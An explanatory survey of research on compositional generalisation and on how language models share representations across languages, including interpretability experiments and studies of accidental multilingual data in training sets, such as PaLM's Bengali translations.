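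With ten digits and ten colours, accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 66% after training on 40 of the 100 combinations to 95% after training on 80. Across several datasets, the networks' internal activity became strongly additive only when training covered at least about three quarters of the possible combinations. A fifth of the combinations can be enough for a model that is already additive, but making a model additive took far more in these experiments. The results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the version of each network that did best on the test pictures.

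Broad pretraining might supply the structure instead. When Uselis and colleagues applied the two-combination method to large pretrained image models, the best model exceeded 90% on some property in every dataset, but results for other properties were much worse. CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, was strongest on colour, while DINOv2, which learned from images alone, was strongest on shape, so a model described as additive is additive only for particular properties.

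*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives a reason to expect more of this structure in models that generalise well. It considers an ideal in which a linear classifier trained on any acceptable sample of combinations is right on the whole grid and assigns the same probabilities whichever sample it was trained on. For yes-or-no properties and a standard training method, the paper proves that this is possible only if the activity is additive and the directions for different properties are at right angles.

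They then measured how much of the variation in pretrained models' activity a sum of separate parts can explain. The shares were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a network with random weights. The directions for different properties were close to right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. Models with higher shares also did better on unseen combinations, as the theory predicts, but this correlation does not establish that the additive structure caused the better results.

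### When the parts interact

Addition fails if the right answer depends on how two parts fit together. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analysed kernel models, which keep a fixed representation of the input and learn only how to weight it. In their setting, two inputs are more similar the more parts they have in common. Such a model can fit any training data, because it can store a separate value for each pair it has seen:

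score for a seen pair = f₁(first part) + f₂(second part) + f₁₂(both parts)

For an unseen pair the last term is missing, so the model can only add the values of the two parts.

That rules out a simple kind of reasoning. Suppose six items belong to two groups, A, B and C in one and D, E and F in the other, and the model has to decide whether two items belong together. It learns that A goes with B and B with C, and from this it should infer that A goes with C. Let a positive score mean "same group", and let the pairs A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C all be unseen. Because the scores are sums, they must satisfy:

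score(A, C) + score(D, F) = score(A, F) + score(D, C)

For all four answers to be correct, both scores on the left of the equation would have to be positive and both on the right negative. The two sides would then be unequal, so at least one answer will be wrong, whatever values the model has learned.

An additive model has no such difficulty with the very similar task of inferring that A is larger than C because A is larger than B and B is larger than C. It can give each item a rank and subtract one rank from the other. It is therefore hard to tell from a task's description whether an additive model can generalise on it.

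Lippl and Stachenfeld found two ways that training data can impair a model's performance on unseen pairs, even when the task is additive. The model may store part of the answer in the term for the whole pair, and that part is lost when the pair is new. It may also rely too much on one member of the pair that happened to go with a particular answer in training. Their theory of kernel models matched the behaviour of several types of deep network on additive tasks. It does not show that every network has the same limits, because most neural networks, unlike kernel models, can change their representation during training.

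### A condition for guaranteed success

A network can handle interactions if it breaks the task into steps and its training has already covered the input to each step. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) turns this idea into a necessary and sufficient condition, with a computer-checked proof written in Lean.

Li's smallest example uses three inputs, each 0 or 1. The task is to compute (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ x₃, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Training covers six of the eight possible combinations of inputs.

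| Input x₁x₂x₃ | Intermediate result x₁ ⊕ x₂ | Answer | Seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | No |

The input 100 is new to the network as a whole sequence, but the network has already done both steps needed to process it. The first step combines 1 and 0, as in 101. The second combines an intermediate result of 1 with a final input of 0, as in 010.

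For this to work, the network's structure has to match the steps of the task, with one part that handles x₁ and x₂ and another that combines the result with x₃. Li calls this structural alignment. The value h that the first part passes to the second must also meet two requirements on the training data.

One requirement is that h must always distinguish an intermediate result of 0 from a result of 1. The choice of training examples can ensure this. Without 001 and 011, the network could fit the other four examples by setting h equal to x₂ and ignoring x₁, but it would then get the input 100 wrong. The example 001 rules this out because it differs from 101 only in x₁ but has a different answer, so h has to depend on x₁.

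The other requirement is that h be minimal, with only two distinct values, one for each possible result. If h instead had a different value for each of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂, the network could still be perfect in training. But for the input 100, the second part would receive the value for "1 and 0" together with a final input of 0, a pairing that did not occur in training. To encourage a minimal h, Li added random noise to it during training and penalised large values.

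The network that met all the requirements got both unseen inputs right in all 25 runs. Removing any one requirement (the two-part structure, the two extra training examples, or the noise and penalty) reduced accuracy on the unseen inputs to 0%, although training accuracy stayed at 100%. Zero is worse than guessing, so these networks had learned rules that fit the training data but gave the opposite answer on the unseen inputs.

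Li assumes that nobody can guarantee success unless each part of the network has already processed every input it will receive in the test. A network that fails this condition may still generalise, by luck or because its training happens to favour the right rule. A violation is therefore a reason to test the model, but it does not prove that the model will fail.

Li's condition also helps explain why zero-shot translation, such as Google's from Portuguese into Spanish, can work and why it is fragile. The model was trained to translate from Portuguese and into Spanish, but not from one to the other. If the encoder's output carries any trace of Portuguese that the decoder relies on, the decoder receives a combination that did not occur in training, as in the example where h had four values. A minimal representation would avoid this by keeping the meaning and dropping the source language.

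*Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for image generation. In its example, a model must generate a peacock eating rice after training on images of peacocks and images of chickens eating rice. Adding a peacock to some rice would not produce the right picture, because the beak and the rice interact. The model can still succeed if it has a separate component for how a beak picks up rice, which it can learn from the chickens. In general, a model can generate a new combination if each component's inputs lie within the range covered by some training combination, which can be different for each component.

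According to Kong and colleagues, shared representations can cover unseen pairings more easily when each component depends on few inputs. If every input has ten possible values, a component with two inputs has 100 possible input combinations, and a component with four has 10,000.

### Do real models have a common meaning space?

Li's condition is hard to check in a large language model because nobody can write down the true steps of most language tasks. The common space of meanings that Zhao and colleagues assume is easier to study in a small model. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to do addition in two artificial languages. Each language had its own words for the numbers 0 to 112, with no words in common and no translations between them. Sums started again from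 0 after 112, like the hours on a clock.

The models learned to add almost perfectly in both languages, and they used nearly the same part of their internal space for both. The overlap between the two sets of main directions was 0.944 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.211 for random sets. When the researchers removed one language's directions, the model could no longer add in the other. But the representations of the same number in the two languages were essentially unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.015. A classifier trained in one language to recognise whether a sum equals zero was right 49% of the time in the other, where guessing would give 50%.

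Addition alone does not determine which words mean the same thing. Doubling every number turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 4 + 6 = 10, which is still true, so the model cannot determine from the sums whether a word means "two" or "four". There are 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers and keep every sum correct.

Riemenschneider and Frank then added a second task, finding the larger of two numbers, which only the correct labels satisfy. The average similarity rose to 0.843, and classifiers for "equals zero" and "equals one" were right about 77% of the time in the other language. Adding subtraction instead determined only the meaning of zero, because a number minus itself is always zero. The "equals zero" classifier reached 81% in the other language, while the "equals one" classifier stayed near chance at 52%. Adding a second copy of the addition task made almost no difference, so the gains did not come just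 from more training.

No trained pair linked these two languages, so the theorem of Zhao and colleagues gave no guarantee for them. The experiment shows that facts about how things relate can partly replace translated sentences. The alignment was still incomplete. Even after training on both addition and the larger-number task, the model's answer in one language, read out through the number words of the other, was correct only 12.5% of the time, although chance was below 1%.

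Real text describes far more relations than arithmetic does, and it also contains translations, names and borrowed words that connect languages directly. A large language model therefore has much more evidence about how languages correspond than these small models had. But there is less evidence for some words and languages than for others, and Riemenschneider and Frank expect rarely mentioned things and low-resource languages to align less reliably.

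## Do current language models share representations across languages?

Language models trained on ordinary text share many representations across languages, mostly in their middle layers. The layers near the input and output are more language-specific. Some kinds of content are shared much more than others. Researchers disagree about whether the shared representations are neutral between languages or lean towards English. Most of the evidence comes from openly available models with up to about 12 billion weights, because the experiments require access to a model's internal activity.

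### How researchers look for sharing

The simplest way to test for shared representations is to compare a model's activity on sentences and their translations, as Johnson and colleagues did with Google's translation system. Similar activity shows that the model represents some feature of both sentences in the same way. That feature may not be their meaning, because a sentence and its translation often also share names, numbers and punctuation.

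Researchers can look more closely by splitting a model's activity into features. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. A related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, is trained to reproduce what the model's layers compute, so researchers can also trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. Researchers label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. If the same feature responds to English "not" and French "ne … pas", the model may have one representation of negation for both languages.

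But as with a direction, the model may not use the feature. The feature might even come from the tool rather than the model. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that such tools also produce interpretable features from untrained networks, and produce different features when retrained.

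Researchers can show that a model uses a feature only by changing the feature and observing the output. They can also copy activity from one run of the model into another, which is called activation patching. In either case, they need to check that an arbitrary change of the same size doesn't have the same effect. In *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026), a push along the direction from English to Chinese in one layer of Qwen 3.5-2B made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random push of equal size. Even a successful intervention is limited evidence, because a very strong push can create activity that never occurs in normal use.

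In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) combined these methods to study negation in six open models, using English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they computed a direction for negation from 150 pairs of sentences, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They then added or subtracted this direction while the model translated other sentences. They counted a trial as a success only if the translation switched from positive to negative or the reverse, stayed in the right language, did not become garbled and kept the rest of its content.

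The direction computed from English alone added negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed it in 77% to 99%, depending on the model and the source language. Random directions typically scored zero. In the three models for which sparse autoencoders were available, changing a single feature was enough. The direction also seems to represent more than the word "not". When the models had translated a Chinese negative with a word such as "unwilling", subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of 44 cases. Most of the main tests used translation into English, so they provide more evidence about how models read negation than about how they write it. However, Nguyen and colleagues got nearly the same directions when they varied the output language.

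### Models trained with and without English

English makes up much of the training data of most language models, so shared representations might depend on one language dominating the data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Four of the models had 12 layers and 178 million weights. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of their training text, and the other four languages made up the rest in equal amounts. A fifth model of the same design was trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

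The researchers trained transcoders on the models' activity and gave each feature a score for how multilingual it was. For a given feature, let A be the number of passages in a language that activate it at least once. The score is the entropy of the feature's distribution over languages, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

p(language) = A(language) / (sum of A over all five languages)

score = −Σ p(language) × log p(language) / log 5

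| Passages that activate the feature | Score |
|---|---|
| All in one language | 0 |
| Half in each of two languages | log 2 / log 5 ≈ 0.43 |
| 60% in English, 10% in each of the others | 0.76 |
| 20% in each of five languages | 1 |

As the third row shows, a feature can score quite high and still respond mostly to English.

For each layer, Harrasse and colleagues averaged the scores, giving more weight to features that were active more often. The average was fairly low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle ones and fell again towards the output. All four models trained with English showed this pattern, even the one trained on 90% English. The model trained without English showed it too, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. Sharing therefore does not require a dominant language, English or any other. Harrasse and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the shared space is a fundamental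 property of the architecture, but one family of small models and five languages are limited evidence for that.

The pattern did not appear in smaller models with four layers and 69 million weights, where every layer scored about the same. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum size to develop separate stages. But they trained these models on simple stories instead of web text, so the training data may also contribute to the difference.

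A high score also does not prove that a feature represents meaning, since one that responds to full stops would score high too. The researchers therefore traced which features contributed to particular answers. When the models completed a list of the seasons, the middle layers used groups of features active in all five languages. When the next word was a preposition, as after "It was a piece", the models relied on language-specific features throughout.

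The researchers also found a shared representation that the model failed to activate in one language. When asked in Arabic for the opposite of "men", the model trained on 90% English did not activate a group of features for men and women that it used in most of the other languages. When the researchers activated the group artificially, the model gave the right answer. They tried many activation strengths to find one that worked, so the experiment shows that the later layers could use these features in Arabic, but not that a small natural increase in activation would have been enough.

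Part of the problem may be how the tokenizer splits Arabic words. Although it was trained on equal amounts of text in each language, it used 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word. About 89% of the Arabic tokens had no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of the English ones. The model's first few layers had to combine the tokens back into words before it could process their meaning, which left a weaker signal for the shared features.

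### The circuit for opposites in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger commercial model released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied it using a transcoder with 30 million features. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then traced the circuit behind each answer, meaning the features involved and the connections between them.

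In all three circuits, features for "small" and "opposite" together activated features for "large", and these features were largely the same across languages. Separate features detected the language, partly from the style of the quotation marks, and led the model to write "large" in that language. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 of the 27 were important enough to remain in the simplified circuit for every prompt, so the model relied on the shared features to different degrees in different languages.

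Lindsey and colleagues then replaced one part of the circuit at a time.

| Part replaced | Source of the new features | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" with "synonym" | An English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the question |
| "Small" with "hot" | An English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the question |
| The language of the question with another | A prompt in the other language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

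Features taken from English thus worked in French and Chinese, and the researchers could change the task, the word and the language separately. A model would need to recombine features in this way to handle a pairing it had not seen in training. Switching the task from opposite to synonym took a strong intervention, with features set to six times their natural level, although the answer began to change at about four times in every language. The examples are also selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

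To see how general the sharing was, they collected paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations and recorded which features each version activated. For each pair of languages they computed:

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in at least one

If a paragraph and its translation each activate 300 features and share 200 of them, they activate 400 distinct features in total, so the overlap is 200/400, or 0.5. The researchers compared the overlap for translations with the overlap for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. As in the small models, sharing was greatest in the middle layers and low at both ends.

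Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference was especially large for pairs of languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. This suggests that larger models share more features, but a comparison of two models cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between them.

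### English or a neutral form?

A representation shared across languages could still be an English one. The main evidence for this view comes from the logit lens, which takes a model's last step, scoring possible next words, and applies it to the activity of an earlier layer. This gives a guess at what the model would write if it stopped there. According to *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026), Wendler and colleagues used this method in 2024 on Llama 2, a model trained mostly on English. They found that when the model translated between two other languages, its middle layers often favoured the English word before the later layers settled on the right language. *LinguaMap* (2026) interprets this and similar findings as signs of internal "English-thinking".

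Other researchers argue that the middle layers represent concepts in no particular language. *LangFIR* (2026) cites Dumas and colleagues (2025), who used activation patching to change the concept and the output language separately. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku also support this view, as do results from the model that Harrasse and colleagues trained without English.

The logit lens may also exaggerate the role of English. It matches a model's activity only to words the model could write, so a language-neutral concept looks English if the closest word is English. Bayazit and colleagues compared it with two other methods on the same activity. The tuned lens first adjusts each layer's activity to resemble the last layer's. The other method ignores words and measures which language's typical activity is closest. The logit lens gave English considerably more weight than either of them did.

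None of the three methods is clearly the right one. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final layer's output, so it may hide a real English stage. The method based on typical activity may detect traces of the input language that have no effect on the answer. Bayazit and colleagues ran no interventions and concluded that the methods measure different things. In translation between languages other than English, they found a strong English signal in Llama 2, a weaker one in Aya-23 and the weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three.

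Lindsey and colleagues take a middle position, that meaning is shared across languages but English is the default language for expressing it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for "large" were multilingual, but they had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages, which depended more on additional features for writing a particular word in a particular language.

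Interventions on other models also suggest a default to English. When Srivastav removed the direction that separates Chinese from English in the last layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, the share of Chinese characters in answers to Chinese prompts fell from 89% to 18%, and the output shifted strongly to English. In Llama-3.2-1B, the share fell from 93% to 26%. Both models are small, and strong interventions in their last layers often led to repetitive text.

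Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, mapped where the choice of language happens. They collected sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another. They copied the activity at the last position of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied activity from a good translation of a different sentence. If both copies improve the translation equally, the copied activity contains no useful information about the particular sentence.

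In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying activations from a run with English as the target language switched the output to English from about layer 16. This worked just as well when the copied run used a different sentence. Information about the sentence began to matter at layer 17. A reading test with four possible answers gave the same result. Copying from a correct run on the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying from a different question left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. The choice between closely related target languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, came in much later layers.

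| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The order was the same in all three models, though in Llama the switch to English was gradual and less cleanly separated from content. The early signal worked equally well when it came from another sentence, so it carries a tendency to answer in English, not an English version of the content. The result is therefore not evidence that models first translate a sentence into English. The experiment examined only one position in the prompt, and the content may have been present earlier at other positions.

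These results also show a weakness in studies that rely on features alone. Copying the full activity switched 76% to 97% of Gemma's outputs to English, but changing the relevant sparse autoencoder features switched only 0% to 5%. Conversely, features clearly distinguished two related languages, Norwegian and Swedish, but changing them at that position had almost no effect on which language the model wrote.

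Another argument for English as a meeting point is unsound. Harrasse and colleagues report that 77% to 84% of the features specific to another language are also specific to English, and that this overlap grows with the share of English in training. They count a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the passages that activate it are in that language. A feature could therefore be specific to two languages only if exactly half of its passages were in each, so the reported overlaps cannot follow from the definition.

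A completely language-neutral space also looks unlikely. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained only on English with matched models trained on English and one other language. It aligns each pair of models using 3,000 common English words, then measures where 1,000 other English concepts fall on 50 scales, such as red to white. In 32 comparisons, the bilingual models' placements differed from those of the English-only models by more than separately trained English-only models differed from one another. The language a model learns alongside English therefore affects how it represents English concepts such as "wedding dress".

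Models can also use English as an intermediate language in the text they write. According to *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), AI agents that can use software tools often translate a task into English, plan in English and then answer. When the study controlled for length, removing the translation tool made results agree less across languages, at least for the three models that relied on it most. Models followed instructions to reason in the task's language less than 1% of the time. A model could write this way whatever form its internal representations take.

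### Grammar is only partly shared

A model may represent a sentence's meaning the same way in two languages and still need different steps to write it correctly in each. In Spanish, it has to match the verb to the subject ("hablo", I speak; "habla", she speaks), while in Swedish it can use "talar" for both.

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) used differences in verb agreement across languages to test when models reuse the same attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one word to another. They studied 29 languages in models from five families. Verbs change with the subject in 24 of the languages and do not in four, while English is an intermediate case.

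Each test used two prompts that differed only in the pronoun, such as "I" and "she". The researchers ran the model on the "I" prompt but copied in the output of one attention head from the "she" prompt. They then measured how far this moved the model towards the verb form for "she". If the gap is the model's score for "speaks" minus its score for "speak", then:

recovery = (gap after copying − gap for "I") / (gap for "she" − gap for "I")

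If the gap is −2 for "I" and +3 for "she", and copying one head's output raises it from −2 to −1, the recovery is 1/5 of the difference. The researchers repeated this for every head to map which heads matter in a language, then correlated the maps of different languages.

The maps were clearly similar among languages whose verbs change with the subject, including some that are not closely related. On a broader measure that also works where the verb stays the same, these languages resembled one another much more than they resembled the four languages without such changes. English was more similar to the first group in the third person singular, where its verb changes, than in the other cases. A model can therefore share a mechanism between two languages for some sentences but not others, depending on whether both languages need the same grammatical step.

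The maps show how much a head matters but not whether it helps or hinders the model in producing the correct form, so two languages' maps could match even if a head had opposite effects in them. This is less of a concern because a second analysis found that heads ranked among the 20 most important in both languages also distributed their attention similarly in the two, with an average similarity of 0.93. Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs that the model got right and used an artificial prompt asking for a conjugation, so their results do not show how much languages share when a model makes mistakes or writes ordinary sentences.

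An earlier case study by Zhang, Yu and colleagues also found evidence of shared grammatical circuits for English and Chinese. Boguraev and colleagues tested 15 languages and three kinds of grammar: whether a verb is singular or plural, whether a pronoun is "he" or "she", and how a question word such as "what" relates to the verb later in the sentence. In each language they trained a direction that switched the model from one form to the other, then applied it to the other languages. In all four models, these directions worked across languages much better than in control tests.

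Transfer was weaker between languages with less similar grammar, though language families alone did not explain the pattern. Boguraev and colleagues found no overall effect of model size, although they had expected smaller models to share more because they have less room for separate mechanisms. Anthropic's comparison suggested that sharing grows with size, but it measured features for whole paragraphs, while the four models Boguraev and colleagues tested ranged only from about 1 to 3.4 billion weights. In the tests of verbs and pronouns, differences in grammar seemed to matter more in the larger models.

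## How do we know an ability was really untrained?

When a language model can do something in a language it supposedly never trained on, the simplest explanation is that its training data contained examples after all. Johnson and colleagues could rule this out for Portuguese and Spanish because they chose which language pairs their system trained on. Developers of large language models instead collect billions of words from the web and sort them with software, and at that scale even a low error rate lets in a lot of unintended text.

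### Foreign text in "English" data

Several studies had found that models trained only on English did surprisingly well in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, checked six of the text collections used to train such models. They ran a language classifier on every line and counted a line as foreign if the classifier's confidence was above 0.6. For C4, a very large collection of web text, they classified only the first 50 million documents, about 14% of the collection.

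Every collection contained non-English text, from about 300,000 to 406 million tokens (words or pieces of words). It made up 0.78% of the training data for RoBERTa, an English model from 2019, and 0.22% of the data for T5, Google's model trained on C4. A small share of a large collection is still a lot of text. For example, 0.5% of 50 billion tokens is 250 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,000 novels. C4 contained non-English text even though its developers had used a classifier to remove it.

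Classifiers make mistakes, so Blevins and Zettlemoyer also read 200 of the flagged lines from each collection. Most were entirely in another language, and a few contained translations. But in one collection of stories, 55 of the 200 lines were in English, often snippets of dialogue, so the totals are only estimates.

They then tested the models in about 50 languages. In one test, a simple classifier had to identify nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from a model's internal activity. For two versions of RoBERTa, the rank correlation between accuracy in a language and the amount of that language in the training data was 0.59 and 0.67, where 1 means perfect agreement. It was about 0.3 for BERT and 0.13 for T5. One likely reason is that BERT and T5 replace many characters from non-Latin scripts with an "unknown" placeholder, so they could learn little from some of the foreign text.

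The amount of training text in a language predicted RoBERTa's accuracy better than the language's similarity to English did, while for BERT the two predicted accuracy about equally well. These are only correlations, because Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not retrain any model without the foreign text. But the counts alone show that the models had been trained on text in many of the languages in which they seemed to work zero-shot.

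### Translations that nobody meant to include

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) also removed the accidental data. They studied PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. Its developers had trained it on 780 billion tokens without deliberately including translation examples.

To find accidental translations, the researchers ran software that labelled each word with its language. They flagged any text with at least ten words in a row labelled as English and at least five in a row labelled as another language. They then split these texts into sentences and matched each sentence in the less common language with the closest one in the other, using a separate model that gives a sentence and its translation similar representations. A match counted as a translation if the two representations were close enough and the sentences passed checks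 on length and language.

About 1.4% of PaLM's training texts were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. Briakou and colleagues found translations to or from English for all 44 languages they studied, ranging from 6.6 million sentence pairs for French to about 5,300 for Gujarati. They put the total at over 30 million pairs, although the figures in their table add up to about 28 million. They did not look for translated single words or for translations between two languages other than English, so PaLM probably saw more translations than they counted. The translations they found were also of good quality. A translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number from a standard dataset.

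The researchers then trained smaller versions of PaLM on samples of its data, each time removing one kind of text and replacing it with an equal amount of other text. The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt.

| Training data | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of text | 12.5 | 24.0 |
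| No detected translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No detected bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| Only text classified as English | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translations appeared in only 0.5% of the training examples, yet removing them cut the smaller model's score by more than half. The larger model lost less than two points. It may depend less on translations, or it may learn more from the ones that the software missed. Missed text also means that the score of 17.3 in the last row, after training on "English", may not show an untrained ability. The classifier had certainly let some foreign text through, and the model could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet.

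*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on models with 1.35 billion weights, each trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and either French, German or Spanish. Removing all documents found to mix the two languages, about 2% of the data, lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. The score fell partly because the models answered in the wrong language, as in the 2019 experiments on Google's design. In a sample of translations from English into German, the share written in German fell from 87% to 44%.

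Putting back only the documents that contained translations, about 0.3% of the data, raised the score to 20.2. Documents that mixed languages without translating were about five times as common, but putting them back raised the score only to 12.4. So most of the translation ability came from a tiny share of the data. The remaining 9.8 points are closer to an untrained ability, although the filter may have missed some documents and the prompts included five sample translations.

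Answering questions across languages depended much less on mixed documents. Without them, the score fell from 30.4% to 27.5% on one test and rose from 21.7% to 23.2% on another. Shao and colleagues also found little change on tests of reasoning and understanding, but some of those results are uninformative. On a yes-or-no test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, all the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had hardly any ability to lose.

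### Did a Google model teach itself Bengali?

PaLM was also the subject of a well-known public claim. In CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, an April 2023 broadcast of *60 Minutes*, the reporter Scott Pelley said that a Google program had adapted on its own to Bengali, a language "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, added that after very little prompting the program could "now translate all of Bengali".

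BuzzFeed News identified the program as PaLM and reported an objection from Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team. She pointed out that 0.026% of PaLM's training data was in Bengali, according to Google's own paper. If that share refers to tokens, it comes to about 200 million. A Google spokesperson replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said the claim was that nobody had trained it to translate or answer questions.

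Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2022), had claimed more specifically at a developer conference that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". But a table by Briakou and colleagues lists 43,046 Bengali–English sentence pairs from 16,138 training texts. The exact number is uncertain because software found the pairs and the researchers hand-checked only a sample of English–French texts. Still, Pichai's claim could be true only if all 43,046 were errors.

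PaLM therefore had some training in Bengali translation, though nobody had planned it. Nobody has shown how much the accidental pairs contributed to the ability. The smaller versions of PaLM could barely translate from low-resource languages, including Bengali, even with all the data, so removing the pairs from their training data could not reveal much. When a clip of the interview resurfaced, NDTV repeated the original story that the model had not been specifically trained for the task.

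### How far a little data can go

Accidental data would be a weak explanation if models needed a lot of text before one language could affect another. To measure how much one small model needed, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained it only on Dutch for 500,000 steps, then on equal amounts of Dutch and English (*Crosslingual Structural Priming and the Pre-Training Dynamics of Bilingual Language Models*).

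Their test used the fact that people tend to repeat a sentence structure they have just heard. English has two ways to describe giving, "gives a hat to the swimmer" and "gives the swimmer a hat", and so does Dutch. The researchers showed the model a Dutch sentence of one type and computed how strongly it then favoured the "to" form in English:

preference = P(form with "to") / [P(form with "to") + P(form without "to")]

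If the model's preference for a sentence structure is higher after a Dutch sentence with the matching structure, the model is using some grammatical information in both languages. This effect became statistically detectable after 120 steps of mixed training, when the model had seen 983,040 English tokens. PaLM's Bengali data was about 200 times as large. But Dutch and English are close relatives, and preferring one sentence structure is far from being able to translate. A slight effect also appeared before the English training began, which Arnett and colleagues suspect came from stray English in the Dutch data.

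Defenders of shared representations can reply that such small amounts of data explain little of the ability on their own. A model that represented each language entirely separately would have to learn Bengali from the Bengali text alone, and 43,046 sentence pairs are very few for learning to translate. On this view, the accidental examples matter because they connect a language to knowledge the model already has.

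*Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) added translation test questions, with their answers, to the training data of a model with 8 billion weights. For Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, it excluded all other text in the language. Even with 100 copies of the test in the data, the model scored below 2 BLEU when translating from these languages into English. Seeing the answers barely helped, presumably because the model had no other text in these languages to connect them to.

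Models can also develop similar internal structures without any mixed text. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared models that had each trained on a single language. At most 0.1% of the text in the main non-English training sets was English. For each pair of models, they used about 4,000 translated sentences to compute a rotation that aligned one model's activity with the other's. On new sentences, the correct translation's activity was the closest match to the rotated activity, among about 1,000 candidates, 89% of the time.

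They then copied the English model's rotated activity for a country name into models of five other languages. This made the capital of the copied country a more likely answer in 66% to 85% of trials, compared with about 50% for random activity. The researchers supplied the translations that linked the models, so this is not an example of untrained translation. But it suggests that a few thousand examples can be enough to connect two languages that a model has learned separately.

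### Learning the test instead of the language

A model's score in a language can also rise because it has learned how the test works. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) fine-tuned seven models on 4,800 four-option reading questions in Arabic dialects. They then tested the models on different questions in three languages related to Arabic (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated ones (Japanese, Korean and French).

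Across all the models, languages related to Arabic gained about 8 percentage points less than the others, after the researchers adjusted for the related languages' lower starting scores. If knowledge of Arabic had carried over, the related languages should have gained most. Results were mixed for the larger of OpenAI's two openly available GPT-OSS models, which gained 33 points in French, compared with 44 in Hebrew and 22 in Amharic, which are both related to Arabic.

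The researchers also let five of the original models reason step by step before answering, with no extra training. The table shows average accuracy over the six languages.

| Model | Original | After Arabic fine-tuning | With reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3% | 78.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.5% | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 75.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 84.0% | 83.3% |
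| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.2% | 90.5% | 87.5% |

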